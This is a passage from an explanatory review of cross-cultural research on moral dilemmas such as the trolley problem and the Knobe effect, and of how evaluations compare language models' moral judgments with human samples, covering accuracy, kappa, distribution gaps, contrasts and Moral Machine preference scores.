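With all exclusions applied, the effects of personal force were between 0.27 and 0.59 standard deviations, and they looked larger in the Eastern and Southern clusters than in the Western one. When participants already familiar with such dilemmas were included, the effects were much more similar across clusters, and in the speedboat dilemma they were almost identical. Bago and colleagues call the effect of personal force culturally universal, at least among the cultures they tested. They also found strong evidence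 in every cluster that people judge an action less acceptable when it uses someone's death as a means.

The results were less clear on Greene's main claim, that personal force and using a death as a means reinforce each other. In the Western cluster, personal force lowered acceptability in the trolley dilemmas by 1.23 points more when the death was a means than when it was a side effect. The extra drop was 1.00 points in the Southern cluster, and there was none in the Eastern cluster. When participants already familiar with such dilemmas were included, the extra drops were 1.17 points (Western), 1.39 (Southern) and 0.85 (Eastern). In the speedboat dilemmas, there was strong evidence of an extra drop only in the Western cluster.

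The Eastern sample was too small to show that Eastern participants judge by a different rule. Bago and colleagues had calculated that they needed 1,800 people in each cluster. After exclusions they had 2,971 in the Western cluster, 690 in the Southern and 323 in the Eastern. When they analysed all participants without exclusions, they found strong evidence of the extra drop in the Eastern cluster too, though again only for trolley dilemmas. Confusion may also have affected the results, since 19 percent of Eastern participants found the dilemmas confusing, compared with 9 percent of Western ones.

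*Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, reports that the project found people in all 45 countries favored the sacrifice more strongly in the switch dilemma than in the footbridge dilemma. But the main tests compared clusters of countries, and many individual countries had too few eligible participants to analyze separately.

Bago and colleagues also predicted that personal force and intention would matter more in collectivist cultures, where people put the group ahead of the individual. They reasoned that guilt and shame make people reluctant to use force, and that people in collectivist cultures feel these emotions more often and more strongly. The planned tests of this prediction were inconclusive. An unplanned analysis of the full sample found moderate evidence for it, but only in the speedboat dilemma when using each country's collectivism score, and only in the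 trolley dilemma when using a measure of each person's own collectivism. The researchers advise caution, and a few moderate results are not surprising with so many measures and versions of the sample.

### Similar people in many places

Most participants in these projects were students or online volunteers. Agreement between such samples shows that an effect is stable among young, educated people in many places, but it cannot reveal an error that all the samples share.

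Agreement among student samples from many countries can look like strong evidence even when every sample underestimates the effect in its country's population. Suppose that, in every country, having to push the victim lowers acceptance of the sacrifice by 30 percentage points among adults under 30 and by 50 points among older adults. Student samples in 42 countries would all show a drop of about 30 points. If a quarter of adults are under 30, the drop in each country's adult population would be 45 points.

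A few studies have used samples meant to represent whole populations. Awad and colleagues describe a 2012 survey by Henrik Ahlenius and Torbjörn Tännsjö that used random samples of 1,000 people in the United States, China and Russia. In all three countries, people accepted the sacrifice more often in the switch dilemma than in the loop. Chinese participants accepted it less often than the others in all three dilemmas. The Moral Machine results showed the same order of dilemmas and the same lower acceptance in China than in the United States.

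The best population evidence concerns the Knobe effect. In *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026) gave the chairman story to 2,295 people from a random sample of the German population. Of those who read the harmful version, 90.5 percent said the chairman acted intentionally, compared with 7.5 percent of those who read the helpful one. This 83-point gap is larger than those in nearly all earlier studies of the same story, including Knobe's in a New York park (59 points) and the one on Lucid (39 points). The earlier studies, which all used convenience samples, found an effect in the same direction, but if Germans are typical, most of them underestimated its size.

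The effect also differed between groups of Germans. After adjustment for other traits, it was 20 points smaller among first-generation immigrants than among natives, 11 points larger among managers than among non-managers, and 7 points smaller among members of a religious community than among non-members. These were exploratory tests of many traits and were not corrected for multiple comparisons, so some differences may be due to chance.

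Even if these subgroup differences are real, they would barely affect a sample's average. First-generation immigrants made up 9 percent of the sample, so leaving them out would raise the overall effect by about 2 points. Leaving out everyone in a religious community would raise it by about 3 points. The 44-point difference between the German sample and Lucid must have other causes, such as inattention, language or how each study asked the question.

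*Examining the replicability of the knobe effect*, an Iranian study by Rasouli Manesh, found no such effect. Rasouli Manesh wrote eight harmful and eight helpful stories and gave each one to 26 university students. Groups of 26 are small, but an effect as large as Knobe's would have shown up in almost any of the eight comparisons. However, the stories were new, so the result may be due to the stories rather than to the students being Iranian.

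### Where the contrast itself disappeared

In all these trolley experiments, effects varied more in size than in direction. In *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions in moral judgment* (2016), H. Clark Barrett and colleagues reported a deeper difference, in how much people's moral judgments depend on whether a wrong was done on purpose or by accident. Most people judge accidental wrongs less harshly, but Awad and colleagues, citing this study and a later one, note that the importance of the distinction varies between cultures and that it disappears in some small-scale societies (communities where people mostly know one another and often live among relatives).

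If the contrast is absent in one society and large in another, no single estimate of its average size applies to both, and weighting an American or European sample could not reveal the difference.

The finding does not directly contradict the trolley results, which concern the finer distinction between harm as a means and harm as a side effect. The engineer in the mine knows in both versions that the sixth worker will die, so neither death is an accident. Bago and colleagues also cite earlier work in which even people in small-scale societies tended to respond to whether a harm was intended. But people who give little weight to whether someone meant harm would probably care little about whether the harm was a means or a side effect.

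Anthropologists disagree about what it means when people judge intentional and accidental wrongs alike. Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, studied reactions to incest in Madagascar, where people expect catastrophe to follow even if the couple did not know they were related. The same people still take intention into account when they discuss other kinds of wrongdoing, and they understand its role even in incest. Astuti and Bloch argue that they are thinking about both who is to blame and what incest would do to society. *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* adds that people everywhere judge some acts only by what happened. Intention could therefore make no difference to how people judge a story in one society because they judge that kind of act only by its outcome, while people in another society do not. To check this, researchers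 would need to test several kinds of wrongdoing in each place.

Other contrasts have held up in small-scale societies. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* compared five small-scale societies with two large ones and found that, overall, people condemned a wrong more severely if it was recent and local than if it happened long ago or far away. However, acceptance of the sacrifice in trolley problems seems to be higher in some small-scale societies and lower in others. *Small-scale utilitarianism* reports high acceptance among horticulturalists in Nicaragua, while *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study in which indigenous people from a remote valley in Papua were less inclined than Canadians to accept the sacrifice.

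American crowdworkers differ much less from other Americans than either group does from the people of a remote Papuan valley, so Barrett and colleagues' result gives little reason to expect a moral contrast found on MTurk to disappear in the American public. There is still good reason, given their result, to doubt that the contrast holds for people in general, and even a perfect random sample of Americans would not remove that doubt.

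## Evaluations that score a model by its agreement with human answers

Across the trolley projects, participants' answers put the dilemmas in the same order of acceptability, but the share who accepted pushing the man ranged from 11 to 51 percent. A language model could reproduce the order but miss most of these percentages, so its result on a test of moral judgment would depend on whether the test scored the order or the percentages.

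### A test for sorting evaluations

An evaluation depends on levels if the model's score can change when the same amount is added to every human answer and the model's answers stay the same. If the score cannot change, only the differences between scenarios matter. The added amount could be half a point on people's average rating of every scenario or, for yes-or-no questions, 5 percentage points on the share of people who accept each act.

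If c is added to the human answer h_j for every scenario *j*, the average distance between the model's answers m_j and the human answers changes from mean |m_j − h_j| to mean |m_j − h_j − c|. A model that had matched people exactly now misses by c on every scenario, while a model that had been too high by c now matches them. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) subtracts people's average rating from the model's, so every difference falls by c. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) compares the share of human replies that call an act acceptable with the share of a model's replies that do, and this distance between two distributions can change in the same way.

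Accuracy changes less predictably. Researchers usually reduce the human answers to one label per scenario and count how often the model gives that label. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) do this in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* with ETHICS, a set of more than 130,000 short moral problems. If the label is the majority answer, adding 5 percentage points to the share of people who accept each act changes the label only where between 45 and 50 percent had accepted it. If a test has no such scenarios, its accuracy scores stay the same.

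Kappa adjusts agreement for chance. It equals (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the share of labels that match and p_e is the share that would match by chance, given how often each side uses each label. Changing a label can change both p_o and p_e. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) uses kappa to compare models with a small group of annotators.

Adding a constant c to every human answer doesn't change a contrast, because (h_1 + c) − (h_2 + c) is still h_1 − h_2. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) uses contrasts to compare how people and models respond when a scenario changes. It measures them in log-odds, so the constant has to be added on that scale. Correlations don't change either, because they measure only whether two sets of answers rise and fall together. Chun (2026), *Moral Orientation and Calibration*, uses a related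 score that compares how much weight six moral concerns, such as purity, carry in people's and models' ratings of online comments. That score also stays the same, because adding a constant to every rating doesn't change the weights.

| Type of score | Example | Who supplied the human reference | Can adding a constant change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on human labels | Hendrycks and colleagues | MTurk workers in the US, Canada and Britain, and Reddit voters | Yes |
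| Kappa | Machidon and colleagues | Five annotators with a Central European background | Yes |
| Average difference in ratings | Kirgis | Members of a US online panel aged 18 to 40 | Yes |
| Distance between distributions | Russo and colleagues | Reddit users who replied to each post | Yes |
| Contrast | *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* | 132 unpaid survey participants | No |
| Correlation or similar | Chun | Annotators of a hate speech dataset | No |

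The last two answers hold only if no human answer reaches the end of its scale, since a ceiling or floor would change the differences between scenarios. The choice of human sample can still matter where the answer is "no", because people who are more lenient only about mercy killing would change both the contrasts and the correlations.

Some evaluations contain both kinds of score. In one of the five parts of ETHICS, models pick the more pleasant of two situations. Making both more pleasant by the same amount doesn't change their order, so this part passes the test. The other parts ask whether an act is wrong, a claim is reasonable or a character trait is present, and a similar shift can change those labels.

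### How common it is to match human verdicts

*Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. All but one asked models for verdicts on cases, and 52 (75 percent) compared those verdicts with a reference standard. The standards included experts' judgments as well as crowdworkers', so not all 52 papers necessarily relied on crowdworkers. Only 28 papers checked whether models gave consistent verdicts, and 10 assessed whether the verdicts were reasonable even if they differed from the reference.

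Snoswell and colleagues note the objection that crowdworkers do not represent the people whom a model may affect, but they also raise a more basic one. They argue that reasonable people disagree on most complex moral problems, so no set of human answers can serve as the truth. Even with a perfect sample, researchers would still have to combine its members' judgments, and majority judgments can contradict each other. Suppose one of three people thinks that Ann made a promise and that breaking it was wrong. The second thinks she made a promise but that breaking it was fine. The third thinks that breaking such a promise would have been wrong but that Ann never made one. Two of the three then believe that Ann made a promise, and two believe that breaking it would be wrong, yet two believe that she did nothing wrong.

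One proposal is to check whether a model's verdict falls within the range that reasonable people could hold. This would make the choice of sample less important where opinion is divided, because either verdict would pass. But someone still has to set the range. If a verdict counted as reasonable when at least 20 percent of people shared it, one shared by 23 percent of crowdworkers and 15 percent of the public would pass in the crowdworker sample and fail in the public one.

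The sample's importance also depends on what researchers say the model can do. Delphi, an early moral judgment model, learned from 1.75 million human judgments, mostly from educated American crowdworkers. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), this narrow source drew criticism particularly because Delphi's makers presented it as a future source of moral judgments and not just as a representation of the data. A sample of educated American crowdworkers is suitable if the aim is to predict what that group would say.

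### When a different sample changes the label

Suppose 56 percent of a crowdworker sample accept an act, but only 47 percent of a population sample do. The majority label is "acceptable" in the first sample and "unacceptable" in the second. A model that calls the act acceptable therefore matches only the crowdworker label, although the two samples differ by just 9 points. If 95 percent of crowdworkers accept an act, the same difference means that 86 percent of the population sample accept it, and the label stays the same.

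Using a new human sample can change a model's accuracy by at most the share of labels that change. If one label in ten changes, a model that scored 85 percent could score anywhere from 75 to 95 percent. Labels are most likely to change on scenarios where people are almost evenly split, so the risk of a different score depends on how many of these a benchmark contains. A benchmark made of clear cases should give similar scores with many different groups of people.

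When only a few raters judge each scenario, chance can affect the label more than the population the raters come from. If three people chosen at random from the first sample judged the act that 56 percent accept, a majority of the three would accept it 59 percent of the time. For three people from the second sample, the figure would be 46 percent. Either trio could easily disagree with the majority of its own sample. For the act that 95 percent accept, a trio would agree with the majority 99 percent of the time.

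Different groups of raters sometimes give similar answers. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), ten raters from a pool of 550 picked the better of two actions in each scenario. Their tendency to favour actions that showed a particular trait was consistent across all the demographic groups recorded. This is some evidence that the mix of raters did not affect the overall averages much, but weaker evidence about labels, because two groups can favour a trait equally often overall while disagreeing about individual scenarios, as happened with the LEGO faces.

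### Clear cases in ETHICS

Hendrycks and colleagues built ETHICS to avoid morally ambiguous cases. They asked MTurk workers to write pairs of similar scenarios, with the narrator doing something clearly wrong in only one of them, and steered them away from divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment. Five other workers then labelled each scenario, and the researchers kept it only if at least four agreed. They collected longer scenarios from a Reddit forum where users describe a personal conflict and others vote on whether they were in the wrong. They required at least 100 votes on each of these, with 95 percent on the same side, and removed highly political or sexual ones.

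The Reddit filter is much stricter than the MTurk one. If people were evenly split on a scenario, at least four of five random workers would agree 37.5 percent of the time. An act that 56 percent of people accept would pass the MTurk filter about 39 percent of the time, and in nearly a third of those cases it would get the minority's label. But the workers had tried to write clear cases, so probably few scenarios this divisive reached the filter.

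To check the labels, Hendrycks and colleagues also had ten MTurk workers in India judge each of the short scenarios in the commonsense morality test. The majority's answer matched the original label 93.9 percent of the time, so switching to the Indian labels could change a model's accuracy on these scenarios by at most 6.1 points. Hendrycks and colleagues suspect that idioms and misunderstandings caused many of the mismatches, which would make the moral disagreement even smaller. But the original labelers were also English-speaking crowdworkers, so the check provides little evidence about how people who don't do paid tasks online would answer.

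A difference of 6 points mattered little when models made many mistakes. In 2020 the best model got about 10 percent of the whole commonsense test wrong, and more than a third of a harder version. For a model that scores 97 percent, 6 points is twice the error rate. Some of the answers still counted as wrong may be ones that other people would agree with.

Agreement on clear cases also reveals little about how a model handles contested ones. Hendrycks and colleagues tested whether models were less certain about some 1,000 Reddit scenarios on which voters were nearly evenly split than about the clear scenarios. On a measure where guessing scores 50 percent, the models scored between 56 and 69 percent. A high score on ETHICS therefore shows that a model recognises widely shared judgments, which is what the researchers designed it to test. Because ETHICS leaves out contested questions, where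 the choice of sample would matter most, its scores are less sensitive to that choice.

### The same labels for different reasons

Machidon and colleagues selected 500 ETHICS items that seemed to require moral thought, 100 from each part. Three people from a pool of five relabelled each item and gave a reason. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority label on 88 to 89 percent of items, with kappas of 0.849 to 0.857. The kappa among the annotators was 0.755, which makes the models look more consistent with the annotators than the annotators were with one another.

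These kappas are probably not comparable. Solving the kappa formula with the published numbers gives a chance agreement of 22 percent for the models and 51 percent for the annotators. The lower figure probably comes from pooling tasks with different answer options, such as "morally wrong" and "trait exhibited". With chance agreement set at 51 percent for both, the best model's kappa would be about 0.77, almost the same as the annotators'. The comparison would still slightly favour the model, because it is scored against a majority answer, which is more stable than one person's.

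Different annotators could have changed many of the labels. Pairs of annotators agreed 88.1 percent of the time on average. With three annotators per item, this means they split two to one on about 18 percent of items, or roughly 90 of the 500, and replacing one annotator could have reversed the label on any of these. The best and worst of the three leading models differed by only about three items, so their ranking could easily change with other annotators.

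The models often chose the same label as the annotators but gave different reasons for it. In one item, a driver who is supposed to pay cash at a toll booth replies, "No because I stole this car." All three annotators and all the models rejected the excuse, but two of the annotators marked it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model marked it morally wrong. Across the items about duties and excuses, "irrelevant" was the annotators' most common verdict on an excuse, at 38 percent, while the three leading models chose "morally wrong" 57 percent of the time. The models also cited promise-keeping much less often than the annotators did.

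This is good evidence that models can match people's labels without matching their reasons. It is less clear that the models reason unlike people in general. For acts that people judged wrong, Machidon and colleagues measured overlap in reasons by dividing the number of moral principles that both sides chose by the number that either chose. The overlap averaged 0.42 between two annotators and 0.35 between an annotator and a model. For the principles behind duties and excuses, the corresponding figures were 0.27 and 0.24. People disagreed with one another about the principles almost as much as they disagreed with the models. The gap was wider in classifying excuses, where two annotators agreed 63 percent of the time and an annotator and a model 54 percent. The five annotators had similar backgrounds, so their answers cannot show which classification most people would choose, and Machidon and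 colleagues warn against treating them as culturally representative.

A stated reason may also have little to do with what produced the label. A better check would be to change the story so that the driver had borrowed the car. People who thought the theft irrelevant should still reject the excuse, while a model whose label depended on the theft might accept it.

### Shares of people who find an act acceptable

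Russo and colleagues collected 1,618 personal dilemmas posted in the second half of 2024 on the Reddit forum that also supplied the longer ETHICS scenarios. Each dilemma had an average of 32 human judgments. They asked each model to judge a dilemma as many times as people had, then compared the model's share of "acceptable" verdicts with the human share, rather than with a majority label. If 60 percent of the human verdicts and 85 percent of the model's were "acceptable", the gap would be 25 points.

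The average gap was 25 points for OpenAI's GPT models and 28 for Anthropic's Claude models. Pooling answers from ten models reduced the average gap to 22 points. Gaps were small when people agreed, but rose to about 34 points for the GPT models and 30 for the pool on the dilemmas that split people most evenly.

Part of this rise is arithmetic. A model that always gives the majority's verdict will miss by 5 points when 95 percent of people share that verdict, and by 45 when 55 percent do. Chance also adds to the gap. With 32 human and 32 model answers to an evenly split dilemma, even a model with the right probability of accepting the act would miss by 10 points on average. But the GPT models' gap was more than three times that size, and they often repeated one verdict on dilemmas that divided people.

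The humans were Reddit users who had chosen to read a stranger's dilemma and reply. Russo and colleagues acknowledge that such people are online, expressive and comfortable discussing personal matters in public, and may not represent the wider population. The Reddit users also read the original posts, while the models read versions that another model had rewritten to disguise their source. In a check, other readers understood the main facts about equally well from either version, so the rewriting probably explains little of the gap.

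A 5-point gap between a model and crowdworkers cannot show that the model differs from the public, because the makeup of the sample could produce a gap that large. Suppose 60 percent of a model's answers accept an act and 55 percent of crowdworkers do. If the sample has 30 percentage points too many liberals, a 17-point difference between liberals and conservatives is enough to shift its average by 5 points. The public's share could then be 50 percent if liberals are more accepting, which is 10 points below the model's, or 60 percent if conservatives are, which matches the model's.

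The same surplus of liberals would create a 30-point gap only if every liberal accepted the act and every conservative rejected it. Other traits could add to the error, but the observed gaps between samples were usually much smaller, such as 9 points on banning sentient AI and 15 on banning gay marriage. A model's gap from the public is at least its gap from the sample minus the sample's gap from the public, both on a single dilemma and on average over many. Even if Reddit users differed from the public by 15 points on the evenly split dilemmas, the GPT models would differ from the public's shares by at least 19 points on average.

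The ranking of models is less certain, because only 3 points separate Claude from GPT and GPT from the pool. Using a different human sample could change the order. For example, if 58 percent of Reddit users but 49 percent of the public accept an act, a model at 60 percent is closer to the Reddit users, while one at 50 percent is closer to the public.

Russo and colleagues also asked models to answer as Reddit users of particular ages and genders, in case demographic differences explained the mismatch. This did not reduce the gap below that of the GPT models. It is a weak test of that explanation because it shows how well models imitate a group, not how a different group of people would have answered. The average gap did fall, from 22 points to 8, when the researchers gave models sets of values that people had often mentioned when discussing similar topics. But this brings the models closer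 to these Reddit users, so some of the improvement may not carry over to the public if the two groups differ.

### Differences from average ratings of moral violations

Kirgis gave 21 models 116 one-sentence scenarios, each about breaking a social convention or violating one moral foundation: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity or liberty. In one, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. The models rated each act from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong), and Kirgis subtracted the average rating people had given in a 2015 survey.

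On average, the models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less harshly. The largest difference was on loyalty. Models still ranked the foundations in roughly the same order as people did. Larger and more capable models from almost every company were further from the human ratings than smaller ones.

The human baseline was not nationally representative, although Kirgis describes it that way. The survey recruited people aged 18 to 40 from a national online panel, with equal numbers of liberals, moderates and conservatives, and excluded those who failed an attention check. The published wrongness ratings come from about 30 people per scenario. Averaging over many scenarios largely cancels random errors, but the absence of people over 40 still affects every average.

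If adults of all ages judged every act 0.3 points more harshly than this sample did, every difference between the model and human ratings would fall by 0.3, and models that looked slightly too harsh about care could turn out to be too lenient. But the contrast between care and loyalty would stay the same. The claim that models lean towards the foundations liberals emphasise rests mainly on that contrast, so it is safer than a claim about how harsh the models are on any one foundation.

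A sample could still distort the contrast if it differed from the public on loyalty in particular. Political differences alone would probably have little effect. In *Many Labs 2*, ideology correlated only 0.14 with the weight people gave to loyalty, authority and purity, so a sample half a standard deviation more conservative would give them just 0.07 standard deviations more weight. Age could matter more. If people over 40 judge disloyalty and disobedience more harshly than younger people do, the gap between the models and the public on these foundations is even larger than in the published figures. Kirgis recommends combining several human samples, and one that included older adults would be the most useful addition.

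## Experiments that compare how models and people react to a changed scenario

Changing one detail of a story, as in the toll booth example, shows more directly what a model's moral judgments depend on. Researchers can compare the shift in the model's judgments with the shift among people who read the same two versions.

Suppose three fictional models rate the mine stories that the fictional crowdworkers rated 4.6 and 3.4.

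| | Side effect | Intended | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.6 | 3.4 | −1.2 |
| Model A | 5.6 | 4.4 | −1.2 |
| Model B | 4.6 | 4.6 | 0 |
| Model C | 4.6 | 2.2 | −2.4 |

Model A rates both stories a full point too leniently, so it would do badly on a test of absolute agreement, but its ratings change with intention exactly as people's do. Model B's ratings match people's perfectly on the side-effect story but don't change with intention. Model C's ratings change in the right direction, but twice as much as people's.

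As with crowdworkers, equal errors on the two versions cancel out of the shift.

### Preferences in the Moral Machine

The self-driving car dilemmas on the Moral Machine website begin with a sudden brake failure. In *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, Takemoto (2024) gave written versions of such dilemmas to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. In one, the car can kill three elderly people crossing on a red signal, or swerve into a barrier and kill its passengers, two adults and a boy. A program generated 50,000 dilemmas by randomly varying nine features, such as the age, sex and number of the potential victims and whether they were people or pets. Takemoto gave GPT-4 only 10,000 of them because of the cost.

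Several features change at once in these dilemmas, so researchers need a way to isolate each one. They use the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which for people rather than pets is

AMCE = mean of [P(spared | people, other features) − P(spared | pets, other features)],

where the mean is over all combinations of the other features. If a dilemma pits people against pets and the car spares the people 80 percent of the time, the AMCE is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. An AMCE is a contrast, so it does not depend on how willing anyone is to answer such questions in general.

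GPT-4 mostly had the same preferences as the website's visitors, but stronger ones. PaLM 2 chose to save the smaller group slightly more often than the larger one (a negative AMCE). When Takemoto asked why, it often answered that fewer people would die, which was false. It may therefore have misread the dilemmas, so its choices are poor evidence that it valued smaller groups more.

*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (Bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2025) extended the test to 52 models. The table gives approximate AMCEs for people and for the GPT-4 versions from 2023 and early 2024.

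| Preference | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| People over pets | 0.6 | above 0.9 |
| Larger group over smaller | 0.6 | above 0.9 |
| Law-abiding over law-breaking | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Female over male | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Fit over overweight | 0.2 | −0.1 |

Some of the exaggeration in these numbers may reflect how little a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, rather than GPT-4 giving more weight to human life than people do. For example, an AMCE of 0.6 could come from a population in which 80 percent always spare the people and 20 percent always spare the pets, while a model that gave the majority's answer every time would score 1.

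Other models also differed from people in direction. Early versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash strongly favoured passengers over pedestrians (−0.7), while the next version favoured pedestrians just as strongly (0.7). The human figure was 0.1. A better human sample could not have predicted this reversal, because it came from a company's update to the model.

Bin Ahmad and Takemoto summarise all nine preferences by calculating each model's distance from people. They square the gap between the model's AMCE and the human one for each feature, add up the squares and take the square root. The distance was between 0.6 and 0.8 for GPT-4, between 0.9 and 1.0 for GPT-4o, and 1.2 for Claude 3 Opus. A model that chose at random would have an AMCE of zero for every feature, so its distance would be about 1.1, going by the rounded human values in the article. By this measure, Claude 3 Opus did no better than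 random choice. However, a model that shared every human preference at double strength would also have a distance of about 1.1, so the measure doesn't distinguish preferences in the wrong direction from preferences of the wrong strength.

*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) tested 75 model configurations and found that the distance between model and human preferences falls as models grow, in proportion to size to the power −0.10. A tenfold increase in size reduces the distance by about 21 percent, so halving it takes a model about a thousand times larger. Models that reason at length before answering were closer to people, especially among the smaller models. The trend is fairly clear, although the sizes of the GPT and Claude models are estimates. As with the earlier result, it does not show whether larger models get more directions right or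 merely have milder preferences.

The models are compared with 40 million decisions by visitors to a website, most of them from Western countries. Takemoto notes that the trend might look different if the comparison used the preferences of a particular culture. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* reports that models' answers also change when the options are relabelled from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* addresses this by giving models the exact wording, options and scales that people saw, then checking separately for a bias towards one position or label.

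### Effects that models share, lack or reverse

The Moral Machine uses only one kind of scenario, whereas Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, repeated eight different psychology studies. They tested GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2, usually collecting 100 responses from each model. Only some of the human effects appeared in every model.

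| Change to the story | Effect on people | Effect on models |
|---|---|---|
| The chairman's programme harms the environment instead of helping it | More say the side effect was intentional | Same direction in all four |
| A risky act turns out badly | Harsher judgments, by up to 0.83 SDs | Harsher by 1.43 SDs or more, except in Gemini Pro |
| Someone breaks a rule when either of two people's acts would have caused the outcome | The rule-breaker seems less of a cause | More of a cause for GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, less for the others |
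| A capable person consents without thinking it through | Consent seems slightly more valid | Consent seems less valid |

In the causation study, Billy and Suzy both walk into a room with a motion detector, and in some versions Billy has orders to stay away. When the detector needed two people to set it off, participants and all four models, including GPT-4, rated Billy as more of a cause if he was breaking an order. When one person was enough, participants rated him as less of a cause if he was breaking an order, perhaps because they imagined him obeying it and realised that the detector would have gone off anyway. GPT-4 still rated him as more of a cause, by 1.2 SDs.

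The reversal on consent is less secure because the human effect is doubtful. On a seven-point scale, people rated consent at 6.38 when a capable person did not think it through and 5.98 when the person did. That difference was significant in the original study but narrowly missed significance when Almeida and colleagues reanalysed the data. All the models rated the unreflective consent as less valid. If the true human difference is zero, the models still differ from people, but by reacting to a change that people ignore rather than by reacting in the opposite direction. Researchers need to know that a contrast would appear again in a new group of people before they count a model as wrong about it.

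Knowing that a contrast is reliable in people is not enough to predict whether a model will share it. *Road Rage Against the Machine* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models for a bias found in both Chinese participants and American MTurk workers, who judged driverless cars more harshly than human drivers for the same accident. GPT-4 showed the bias in Chinese and in English, but GPT-3.5 did not. Chu and colleagues then wrote a new crash story that neither model was likely to have seen in training, and both models and a new group of people showed the bias. The human evidence was equally good in all three studies, so it could not have been used to predict when GPT-3.5 would show the bias.

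Cheung, Maier and Lieder, in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), report another exaggerated effect, in which models favoured inaction over action even more than people did. This bias would make a model look too strict in any dilemma where helping requires breaking a rule. But if both versions of a story ask whether to act, the bias lowers acceptance in both and largely cancels out when the two are compared. It would therefore distort a comparison of models' and people's verdicts on one version more than a comparison of how much their verdicts shift between versions.

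### Comparing the size of two shifts

A researcher needs only the sign of each shift to tell whether a model reacts in the same direction as people. Comparing the sizes of the shifts also requires a common unit. The table shows how much more blame and causal responsibility the machine driver received in Chu and colleagues' first study, on scales from 1 to 10. The figures for people come from 325 Chinese participants in an earlier experiment.

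| Machine driver minus human driver | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Blame, in points | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Blame, in SDs | 0.27 | 0.99 |
| Causal responsibility, in points | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| Causal responsibility, in SDs | 0.36 | 0.75 |

GPT-4's bias on causal responsibility is twice as large as the human bias when measured in standard deviations but smaller when measured in points, because GPT-4's answers varied much less than people's. In points, neither gap between GPT-4 and the human participants is larger than chance could easily produce. GPT-4's ratings of causal responsibility also could not rise much, because it already gave the human driver an average of 9.32 out of 10.

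The standard deviation (SD) of people's ratings mostly reflects disagreement between individuals, while the SD of a model's repeated answers to the same question reflects randomness in its output, which researchers can adjust with a setting called temperature. Almeida and colleagues raised GPT-4's temperature above its default to get more varied answers. A different temperature could have changed the effects in SDs while leaving the average ratings almost the same. It would be safer to report both shifts in points, or to divide both by the human SD. By the second method, GPT-4's extra blame for the machine is about 0.38 SDs, compared with 0.27 for people.

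The choice of human sample affects the size of the effect more than its direction, as the chairman story shows. GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Gemini Pro always labeled the harmful side effect intentional and never the helpful one, a gap of 100 percentage points. The human gap was 39 points on Lucid and 83 in the random sample of Germans. Both samples therefore show the same effect as the models, but the models' gap is 61 points larger than the Lucid gap and only 17 points larger than the German one. A comparison with Lucid alone would make the models look far too sensitive, though inattention on Lucid may explain much of the difference.

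### Matching the verdict and matching the reaction

*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, from March 2026, tests whether models that agree with people on an original dilemma also react like people when its context changes. It uses 302 dilemmas in which one of two actions breaks a common moral rule. In one, the only way to save a gang's hostages is to kill the gang's leader. One variation adds that killing the leader could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes. Another describes the hostages' terrified screams, and a third replaces the hostages with the reader's own family. GPT-4o drafted the variations and the researchers reviewed them. Not every variation suited every dilemma, so only 108 have all three.

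Each of 22 models answered every version 60 times, in three question formats and with the options in both orders. The shift is the share of answers that break the rule in the changed dilemma minus the share in the original. Most shifts were between 5 and 15 percentage points towards breaking the rule. Models that followed the rules in the original dilemmas shifted about as much as the others.

Every variation gives the reader another reason to break the rule, so checking whether models shift in the same direction as people is a weak test. Because the study has no variations with irrelevant details, part of the shift after added consequences or suffering could come from the longer text, which grew by at least 10 words. Length is a poor explanation for the shift in the family variation, which is barely longer than the original.

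For comparison, 132 unpaid volunteers answered 20 of the dilemmas, and each person saw one version of each dilemma. The next table gives the average shifts in percentage points. The model averages come from the 108 dilemmas with all three variations, so the columns cover different sets of dilemmas.

| Added detail | People | Open models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good consequences | 8.3 | 11.1 | 9.1 |
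| Vivid suffering | 10.5 | 5.8 | 7.7 |
| Close relationship | 12.2 | 4.8 | 6.3 |

The models reacted most to consequences, while the people reacted most to relationships. The study links the human pattern to quick, emotional judgment, and the volunteers were told to follow their gut feeling. But the order of the human effects is uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval is 5 to 19 points for relationships and 4 to 13 for consequences, so the two effects could easily be equal. The models' order is better established on average, though some models departed from it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, reacted more to suffering and relationships than to consequences.

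The study then scores each model on agreement and sensitivity. To measure agreement, it classifies each original dilemma by whether most answers favor breaking the rule, most favor keeping it, or opinion is divided, and counts how often the model's answers and the volunteers' answers fall in the same class. To measure sensitivity, it calculates a rank correlation, which shows whether the dilemmas where people's answers shifted most are also those where the model's answers shifted most.

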